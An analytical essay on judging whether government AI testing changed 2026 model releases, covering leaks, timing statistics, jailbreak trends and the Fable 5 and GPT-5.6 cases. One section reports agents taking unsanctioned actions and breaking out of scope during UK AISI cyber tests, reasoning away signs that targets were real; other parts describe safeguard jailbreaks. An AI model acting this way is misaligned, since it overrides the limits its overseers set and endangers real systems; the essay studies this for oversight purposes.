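Anyone assessing a leak or anonymous briefing should first ask how the source knows. Someone who was in the meeting is a first-hand source, while a person "familiar with the matter" may have negotiated the deal or heard about it from a colleague. It also matters whether the journalist saw a document. An email has a date and fixed wording, whereas people misremember the order of events, especially after a quarrel. But a document can also mislead if it is a draft that nobody adopted.

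A source's motive is a reason to doubt only the parts of the story that it could have distorted. British officials who wanted their access back had reason to exaggerate the alarm in Whitehall, but much less reason to invent the loss of access, which Anthropic could have denied. The American official who called the US-first request a standing policy had reason to make it look routine.

The reader should count sources rather than outlets. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried Reuters' summary of the Politico story, so it added no evidence. Bloomberg's report added evidence because Bloomberg had its own source, a British official. Finally, the reader should check whether a later official statement or action matched the leak. A refusal to comment does not count as a match, since governments refuse to comment on both true and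 false stories.

| Claim and first outlet | How the source knew | Document? | Separate source elsewhere? | Later official match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 (Financial Times) | Not stated | Anthropic's public post is consistent | Not needed after the match | Yes, the institute's director |
| The US asked to test first (Politico) | Senior official in the administration | None reported | Yes, a British official to Bloomberg | No |
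| The US dropped the request (Telegraph) | Not stated in Reuters' summary | None reported | No | No |
| The White House would not publish the framework (Axios) | Familiar with the discussions | None reported | No | Yes, the refusal of 30 October |
| The framework excludes open models (Axios) | Briefed on White House meetings | None reported | No | No |

The Mythos 5.1 report is the strongest, and the Telegraph's report on whether British testing has resumed is the weakest. Each grade applies to one claim, not to a whole article. De Zoete confirmed that the institute lacked access, but not how worried Whitehall was.

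### Disputes leak and routine fixes do not

People usually call a journalist when they have lost an argument, and rarely to say that a tester reported a flaw and an engineer fixed it. A reader who judged every leak correctly could therefore still get the wrong picture of the testing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers report 100 findings, and the developer quietly fixes 90 and disputes the other ten. If each fix has a 1% chance of leaking and each dispute a 30% chance, outsiders should expect about one leak about a fix and three about disputes. About three-quarters of the leaks would then concern disputes, even though only a tenth of the findings were disputed. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew the two leak rates, but nobody does.

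The lack of a leaked story about an ignored finding is only slightly reassuring. If a company ignored three serious findings and each had an independent 30% chance of leaking, there would still be about a one in three chance that none leaked.

### What discourages sources

Few people know what a government tester told a developer. UK AISI's results go only to named staff, so an employer investigating a leak has few suspects. People who have left can talk more freely, as the former officials who described CAISI's reporting line did, but what they say is often general. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" but cited no particular test or decision.

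On October 9th OpenAI gave its staff another reason for caution when it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for developers, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

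Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule against people whose criticism it dislikes. METR is not a government body, so the case is not evidence about what government testing changed, but it could affect whether future sources come forward. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An employee who had seen OpenAI ignore a government finding would probably also be reluctant to speak up.

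California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. A developer of frontier models may not punish an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Here the law requires the company to answer a counterfactual question much like the one about whether testing changed a release.

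The act protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act on the report. That would presumably include CAISI, but not journalists, METR or UK AISI. The report must also concern a danger or violation. A materially false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk breaks the act, so an employee who knew that a developer had lied about fixing a dangerous flaw could report it. The act would not protect an employee who disclosed that a government finding had delayed a launch for a good reason, because there would be no danger or violation to report.

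## Using the timing of safeguard changes and releases

Outsiders can compare public dates. If a developer tightens a safety classifier a few days after government testers examined it, the timing is consistent with the testing having caused the change. But developers change safeguards often, so some changes will come soon after a test by coincidence. Timing is evidence of influence only if changes come soon after tests more often than they would if testing had no effect.

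To check whether government tests lead to changes in safeguards or releases, an outsider can list the dates of every known test window, safeguard update, policy change and launch. Before looking at how the dates fall, the outsider decides how soon after a test a change must come to count as a hit. The outsider then compares the number of hits with the number expected from the developer's usual rate of change.

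The cut-off should depend on how fast a developer could respond. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a week is a generous cut-off for a patch. A redesign like Anthropic's could take months, and in that time a developer will almost certainly change something anyway. Timing is therefore more useful for judging quick repairs than redesigns, which are the changes that matter most.

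### Where the dates come from

Launch dates are easy to find. Most of the others are missing or imprecise.

The AI Security Institute keeps a dated list of its posts, many of which name the models it tested, but the dates show when the posts were published. A post of 26 November 2025 covers three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, but readers can't tell from it when the institute tested the snapshot. OpenAI reported some of the institute's results on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but the institute didn't publish its own post about them until 28 September. Anyone who mistook the post's date for the test date would conclude that the testing came weeks after the launch.

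System cards have other gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days for its tests and that UK AISI had "a limited amount of testing time", but it does not say when either began. Its change log has six entries between 9 and 29 September, but they record changes to the document, such as corrected scores and new appendices. OpenAI also wrote that it had updated its cybersecurity safety policy, but gave no date. It warned that the scores listed for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so models evidently change after launch, but the card does not say when.

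For CAISI there is even less, since it largely stopped publishing its findings in June 2026.

When the exact date of an event is unknown, a careful timeline gives a range, such as "between 1 and 20 May". If part of the range falls outside the cut-off, the event counts as unknown, not as a hit.

This method doesn't work when testing is continuous. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week to discuss OpenAI's biological safeguards. Counting changes within seven days of a meeting would therefore include almost all changes made in those months, even if the institute had influenced none of them.

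### An invented example

Suppose a developer changes its safeguards at random, once every 14 days on average, and ignores government testers. The chance that it makes no change in a given week is e^(−7/14), or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one change in the week after any test is about 39%.

Now suppose that government testers run five tests, and a safeguard change follows four of them within a week. The chance of at least four hits in five tests is

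5 × 0.39⁴ × 0.61 + 0.39⁵ ≈ 0.08

A developer that ignored every finding would produce this pattern about 8% of the time, or one time in 12.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the pattern would be if the testing did have influence, so the chance of influence is not simply 92%. Suppose each test had a 50% chance of causing a quick change, in addition to the developer's ordinary changes. The chance of a hit would rise to 70% per test, and the chance of at least four hits to 52%. The likelihood ratio would then be 52 to 8, or about 6, and someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of influence at 86%.

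This calculation is valid only if the analyst chooses the window before seeing the dates. Suppose the next changes came 4, 9, 12, 13 and 26 days after the five tests. Only one falls within a week, but an analyst who had seen the dates could choose a two-week window and report that changes followed four of the five tests. The table shows how often a developer that ignores the testers would pass with each window.

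| Window after the test | Chance of a hit per test | Chance of at least four hits in five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19% | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 39% | 8% |
| 14 days | 63% | 39% |
| 28 days | 86% | 86% |

An analyst who stretches the window to four weeks will usually find "four out of five", whatever the developer did.

Counting changes in the week before each test as possible anticipation effects doubles a seven-day window to 14 days and raises the chance of a false pattern from 8% to 39%. Deciding afterwards that a policy edit or a wave of account bans counts as a safeguard change similarly raises that chance. The analyst can still study anticipation effects, but has to include them in the rule from the start and use the higher baseline.

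### Tests and changes share a schedule

The 8% figure also depends on developers changing safeguards at the same rate all year, which they probably don't. Developers tend to schedule outside tests shortly before a launch, when they are also finishing the safeguards.

Suppose the developer in the example changes its safeguards every five days on average in the run-up to a launch, instead of every 14. Even if it ignores the testers, a change will follow a test within a week 75% of the time, and the chance that this happens for at least four of the five tests is 64%. If each test also has a 50% chance of causing a quick change, that figure rises to 88%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so the same five dates justify 58% confidence that the testing influences the changes, down from 86% in the original example.

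Sometimes the safeguard change causes the test. Anthropic gave government testers several successive versions of its classifiers before deployment. In that arrangement, a new version leads to a test, and another version follows because Anthropic is still developing the classifiers. The dates would look the same whether the testers improved the later version a great deal or not at all.

Launch dates also move for reasons other than testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September 2026, and neither explained the timing. A company that hurries to match a rival may cancel out a delay that testing would otherwise have caused. A government can also order a change to launch dates, as the US did with Fable 5 in June.

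New capabilities can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it tightened its internal controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It tightened them again soon afterwards, when it determined that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that none of its earlier models had reached. If a government test had taken place in those weeks, anyone judging by timing alone would have credited the testers with both changes.

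A partial remedy is to compare the week after a government test with a week at the same distance from another launch that had no government test. This removes the effect of the launch schedule if the two launches are otherwise alike.

### Comparisons that do better

Comparing tested models with untested ones could mislead us about the effect of testing, because developers and governments choose which models to test. They presumably choose the most capable ones, which would get stronger safeguards even without testing. The British government also refuses to say which models it has tested, which makes it hard to sort models into the two groups.

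A single case can prove little. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic found in its safety tests that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Neither result shows what a British test would have changed, and American agencies may have tested the model.

A second design compares the same developer before and after it signs a testing agreement. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but safeguards were improving across much of the industry, so almost any developer might look better afterwards. A comparison with a developer that signed no agreement can correct for this. Suppose a developer made four safeguard changes before each launch in the period before signing and nine in the period after, while a rival without an agreement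 went from four to seven. The rival's three extra changes are an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which leaves two that the agreement might explain.

The real agreements don't fit this design well. AI Security Institute posts date its research agreement with Google DeepMind to 11 December 2025, but that agreement expanded an existing partnership, so the months before it are not a period without testing. The institute's collaboration with Microsoft dates from 5 May 2026, and Microsoft signed with CAISI the same month, so a change in Microsoft's behaviour could be due to either government. Companies also choose when to sign, so one that has just decided to spend more on safety might sign an agreement and strengthen its safeguards because of that decision.

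The best design would compare two developers whose products have the same weakness, when only one of them has received the finding. If the informed developer fixed the weakness promptly and the other did not, the second developer's behaviour would be a fairly good guide to what the first would have done without the finding. If both fixed it in the same week, something else probably prompted the fixes. But outsiders rarely know who received a finding, and testers who know of a danger in two products have good reason to warn both companies. Some findings also become public, after which any developer can respond. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

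These comparisons are unlikely to produce firm statistics because there are too few models. At the invented developer that changes its safeguards every 14 days, testing might cause a quick change half the time. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would then need nearly 20 tests for an 80% chance of detecting that influence. If testing caused a quick change only one time in five, the analyst would need roughly 100 tests.

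UK AISI had tested "over 30" models by April 2026, but the public has usable dates for only a few of them. Most of the important ones come from three companies. Successive models from one company share staff, safeguards and habits, so an analyst would learn much less from ten tests at OpenAI than from ten tests at ten developers.

### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

Another approach is to ignore individual dates and ask whether safeguards have become stronger since government testing began. The best public evidence on this question is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares attacks on two leading AI systems released six months apart.

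In both cases, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer requests related to biological misuse. Against the earlier system, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Against the later system, the expert needed more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The institute estimated that the later attack took about 40 times as much effort.

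This is good evidence that the second system had stronger safeguards. The institute's testers had presumably become more skilled in the meantime, which should have made the second attack quicker. However, the 10-minute attack was quick partly because somebody else had already published a working one. The institute did not name the systems or say whether they came from the same company. If they came from two companies, the figures do not show that either company improved its safeguards.

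The figures also don't show who was responsible for the progress. The AI Security Institute wrote that it followed new layers of protection at several companies, including safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The institute's own testing may have been part of that last effort, but it did not estimate how much its testing contributed. It attributed the differences between systems mainly to how much work the companies put into their defences and which products they chose to protect best.

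At the launch, Narayan described working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* quoted him and then reported the increase from minutes to hours. A reader could easily conclude that this work caused the increase, but the institute had not shown that.

The uneven progress in safeguards does little to show whether UK AISI's work made the difference. Progress was strongest against biological misuse, where UK AISI worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. It was much more limited elsewhere, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. That pattern is what one would expect if the institute's work had been responsible. But it could also have arisen because companies had built extra defences against biological misuse, where the potential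 harm is so great. The institute also noted that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users.

Later results don't show the trend continuing or reversing. UK AISI needed six hours against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but that figure isn't comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse.

### Following a published finding

An outsider who knows what testers found can look for a safeguard change that matches the finding. A matching change is much more informative than one that merely comes soon afterwards. Suppose only one in ten safeguard changes in the invented example concerns the weakness the testers reported. The chance that a matching change comes within a week by accident is then about 5%, compared with 39% for a change of any kind. Confidentiality usually rules out this check, but the case of the agents that misbehaved during UK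 AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 is an exception.

The AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covered its public account on 6 August. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models had similar numbers of runs, 43 and 35. But the totals are a poor measure of how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some of the instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

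The institute's own response is the easiest to follow. It promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it posted an update on its security changes and the remaining work, and on 23 October it posted an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. These changes affect how a government tests models, not what a developer releases.

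The finding also seems to have affected what OpenAI disclosed at its next major launch. UK AISI built a new test from "recently observed cases" of models attacking real open-source projects, probably including the case it had discovered itself, and ran the test on GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card on 3 September, 37 days after the institute discovered the incident. Astra carried out attacks outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

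This is strong evidence that government testing changed a disclosure, because OpenAI would have had no results to report without the test. It is much weaker evidence of a change to the model, its safeguards or the launch date. OpenAI did not connect any repair to the result, and left the result out of the seven-point safety overview at the start of the card. It did introduce a system that monitors Astra's actions when customers use it and can pause a conversation, which would be a sensible response to the July incident. But OpenAI based that system on one it already used internally, and its Hugging Face incident had given it a separate reason to worry about agents exceeding their instructions.

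Anthropic's response is hard to trace for a similar reason. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during its own cyber evaluations. It had disclosed three of them on 30 July, two days after UK AISI discovered its incident, and it left the UK AISI incident for a later assessment. Anthropic said it had since added new pre-release tests, which it presented as a response to its own incidents. One of them is a misconfigured hacking challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope. This closely resembles what went wrong at UK AISI, so an outsider matching findings to changes would probably attribute the test to the institute's finding.

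Anthropic's later models also behaved better in simulation, with Opus 5 improving on Mythos 5 about as much as Mythos 5.1 did. Mythos 5's behaviour came from biased reasoning, in which the model explained away signs that its targets were real. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for this reasoning, but thought that newer training environments had caused the improvement. It also found that such reasoning had generally become less common across its released models since the Claude 4 series, so a British test in July 2026 cannot have started the decline.

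## Two releases the US government openly changed in June 2026

In most public cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a government changed a release. In June 2026, the US government openly changed two. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and it got OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers before anyone else. Nobody doubts the government's influence in these cases, so the narrower question is how much its testing contributed to the changes.

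A government can change a release without testing anything, so each case needs separate judgments on whether the government changed the release, whether government testing triggered the action, and whether government testing shaped how the action ended.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and the government did not object.

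On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic left them up. At about 5.30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter putting the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

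The government allowed the models back online in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

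### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that Amazon's finding was minor. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin against dangerous ones. It said Amazon's technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within this margin. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

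Administration officials thought the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government wouldn't have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything.

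A better argument for intervening came from outside the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without strong safeguards was too risky for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that the public version might carry much the same risk if people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards.

Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that AI models need to answer them. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action,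 according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Anthropic seems to have had the stronger technical argument. It named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the comparison and contradicted it. The experts' support is somewhat less independent than it looks, because Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. A demonstration on a few simple bugs also doesn't show how much more the same technique could do. Nobody has published what the five other companies told officials.

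### What testing contributed to the Fable 5 case

The government certainly changed this release. Fable 5 was already on sale, and Anthropic had just declined a request to withdraw it, so the model would almost certainly have stayed online without the order. Evidence this clear of what would have happened without government action is rare.

Government testing probably did not trigger the order. Every account traces the alarm to Amazon's report. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the demand to take the models down, while even UK AISI's lightest round of tests takes a few days. CAISI could have checked a known technique much faster, but no official has said it did.

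UK AISI may have found similar problems before Fable 5 came out, according to a peer who spoke in the House of Lords on 16 June. If so, its findings did not stop the launch, while Amazon's finding led to the model being taken offline within about a day. Amazon's finding may have been no more serious, but Amazon took it to people with the legal power to act. Nobody has said whether American officials knew about the British findings.

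It is harder to say whether testing shaped how the episode ended. Anthropic wrote that it trained the new classifier while working closely with the government, and that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It therefore addresses Amazon's finding, and no public evidence links it to any weakness CAISI found.

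CAISI's known role was to check the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This summary favours Anthropic, and CAISI has not published its own. By then, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public. Still, CAISI very probably did run the tests and report good results, because Anthropic would have been reckless to invent the support of a Commerce Department centre on the day the department lifted the controls.

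That result is an odd explanation for lifting the controls, because CAISI apparently praised the old safeguards too. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government had little reason to impose controls on 12 June, and the new classifier was not what made the model acceptable. Anthropic did not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. If it tested them before the order, officials overrode or ignored their own testers. If it tested them afterwards, the result may have helped persuade officials that they had overreacted.

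Lutnick's statements don't resolve this. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. "Analyze" might refer to CAISI's tests. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the formal withdrawal rested on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people it shouldn't. A different office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, did that evaluation. BIS may or may not have used CAISI's results.

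Anthropic's promises also mattered. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. The commitments would have been useful to the government whatever CAISI had found.

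The partial approval of 26 June is further evidence that testing was not the only consideration. The government restored Mythos 5 first, although it has weaker safeguards than Fable 5. The government relied on limiting who could use the model, which requires a list of trusted organisations but no classifier test.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government had asked for a staged release. In a memo the next day, which The Information reported, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

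The request came from two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Altman on 24 June to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware described the call as a warning not to release the model to the public without that approval.

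The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It also said Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, fell short of "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its risk framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

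Although the model fell below that threshold, OpenAI had rated it "High", the next level down, so the company did not consider it harmless. The threshold determines only what OpenAI's own rules require, and the government was free to use a lower one.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI after additional testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone decide timing and scope, and pointed to Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory preclearance. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

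### How much of the delay was the government's doing?

The government changed this release, but how much is less certain than with Fable 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had known that it might have to stagger the launch, but it hadn't expected a limit of about 20 partners or government approval of each one. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the "phased release" in its announcement, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

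That may have been OpenAI presenting something it had to do as something it wanted to do. But OpenAI may have chosen some kind of staged release anyway, in which case the government only made the first group smaller, picked its members and perhaps lengthened the wait. OpenAI's launch plan from before the request would show which is true, but it is not public.

The official's remark about permission is probably legally correct, but it describes what happened poorly. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had seen the government shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier, after the competitor declined a request. One person familiar with that case told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House.

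### The trigger was a category, not a published test result

No official publicly cited a test result when asking OpenAI to hold back. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". This fits what an administration official had told Axios after the Fable 5 order, that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

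The decision that GPT-5.6 belonged in that category could have been based on a government test, but officials who had spent a month looking at OpenAI's own results could have reached it from those alone. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how far models can get in attacking a browser's code.

The government may also have acted because its testing was unfinished, as Lutnick's question to Altman suggests. If some agencies had not yet examined the model, officials might have wanted a delay whatever the tests eventually found. Having a testing programme would then have influenced the release date without producing a finding, but a two-week delay does not make a model safer if the developer changes nothing.

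### What changed in GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 9 July

Altman said on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials. According to Quartz, he named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and described a process in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He didn't say what the changes were, as Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* The phrase could refer to a rebuilt classifier or a revised customer list.

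OpenAI published a system card at each stage, so outsiders can look for the changes. The table compares the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the card for the general release.

| Subject | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Share of risky cyber test cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
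| Blocking of potentially harmful cyber activity by Sol's safeguards | No comparison with earlier models | About ten times more than earlier models |
| UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | No section | Universal jailbreaks in every round, with mitigations for those reported |
| Trusted users of the most sensitive cyber abilities | Identity checks | Identity checks, stricter account security, and extra limits on high-risk entities and countries |

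The tenfold increase may not be one of Altman's changes, even though OpenAI mentioned it only in July. OpenAI was comparing Sol with previous models, not with the version it had released two weeks earlier, so the stricter blocking may already have been in place on 26 June. The monitoring system's score on risky cyber cases hardly changed, and its biology scores did not change. This makes it less likely that OpenAI rebuilt the monitors during the preview, but the scores cover only one part of the safeguards, so a large change elsewhere is still possible.

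OpenAI had also finished some of the work before the preview began. The June card already reported the fixes that blocked OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, so the extra two weeks of government testing cannot have caused that improvement.

The limits on high-risk entities and countries are more suggestive of government influence, because governments typically want to keep hacking tools away from foreign adversaries. These limits may be among the changes Altman meant. However, in the June card OpenAI referred readers to a separate announcement for details of its trusted-access programme, so some of the rules could be older than the July card.

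Testing by UK AISI may also have led to changes. OpenAI did not date the rounds of testing in which UK AISI found universal jailbreaks. If some of those rounds fell between 26 June and 9 July, the American delay gave OpenAI time to act on the British findings before the public got the model. Any resulting changes would then be due to both the American delay and the British testing.

Little about CAISI's contribution is public. Unlike the GPT-5.5 card, the GPT-5.6 card has no section on CAISI's tests, although CAISI had reportedly just done the testing that preceded approval. The order to stop publishing may explain the omission. Because of that order, CAISI has also given no public account of the "many changes", though it is best placed to describe them.

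Government testing therefore probably helped end the restrictions on GPT-5.6, at least as a step that officials wanted to complete. Axios reported on 26 June that the government supported a wider launch if the additional testing period raised no concerns, and the launch followed once CAISI had tested the model. It is unknown whether the testing also improved the model.

### Legal power, politics and other people's findings

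The public record suggests that Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5, officials used export controls, and CAISI checked the safeguards. An outsider who knew only that CAISI tested the model, Anthropic added a new classifier, and the model returned would naturally conclude that CAISI found the weakness and Anthropic fixed it. Those three facts would be about equally likely under both accounts, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

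A visible change to a release after contact with a government can come from the government's legal power. The office that acted is a useful clue, but an outsider has to identify it precisely, because BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department under Lutnick. A headline such as "Commerce clears Fable 5" could refer to a licensing decision, a laboratory result or a cabinet secretary's agreement with a company.

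Politics can also change a release. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had presented the Fable 5 launch to Anthropic as the first test case for the new executive order. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

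Timing helps explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. Fable 5 was already in public use, so the government could no longer ask Anthropic for a limited launch. But officials also cited mistrust of Anthropic, which no model test measures, as a reason for the order.

The finding behind a change may also come from a third party. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells cloud services to governments and companies, so it had reasons to look for flaws and could reach senior officials. When a government changes a release because of such a report, its own testers may not have been involved.

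These possibilities leave different gaps in the evidence for each case.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government change the release? | Yes. Nothing important is missing. | Yes. OpenAI's earlier launch plan is missing. |
| Did government testing trigger the action? | Probably not. It is unknown whether CAISI checked Amazon's report before the order. | Unclear. Officials cited a level of capability, but not how they had measured it. |
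| Did government testing shape how it ended? | Probably, as a check on the safeguards. The dates and CAISI's own conclusions are missing. | Probably, as a step before general release. A list of the changes, and of who asked for each, is missing. |

### The view that testers made the settlements possible

Someone who values the testers could accept all of this and still think it understates what they did. Officials such as Lutnick and Bessent cannot judge for themselves whether a classifier works. In June they distrusted Anthropic, and outside experts' assurances had not persuaded them to lift the order. They needed specialists who understood the technology and worked for the government. Without CAISI, on this view, the officials would have had to take Anthropic's word or keep the model offline, and they had already shown that they preferred to keep it offline.

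The same reasoning applies to OpenAI. Its engineers went to Washington to answer technical questions, which would have been pointless if nobody there could understand the answers. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In September he called the review of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

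Compliments of this kind are easy to give, and Altman needed the government's goodwill for his next launch. He made the September remark at a G20 meeting where Lutnick interviewed him. Anthropic made more demanding promises. It undertook to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign its own technical staff to work alongside them, and provide a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic might have done this because it had learned that a well-informed tester is its best protection against a badly informed order. The promises might also have been a condition of getting Fable 5 back, and Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls makes that reading hard to dismiss.

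The argument is plausible, and it is stronger for GPT-5.6 because the reported plan included further testing from the start. For Fable 5, it depends on whether officials would have accepted the new classifier and the written commitments without CAISI's assurance, which nobody involved has said. Officials might also have turned to the National Security Agency or a private laboratory, so CAISI may have been replaceable.

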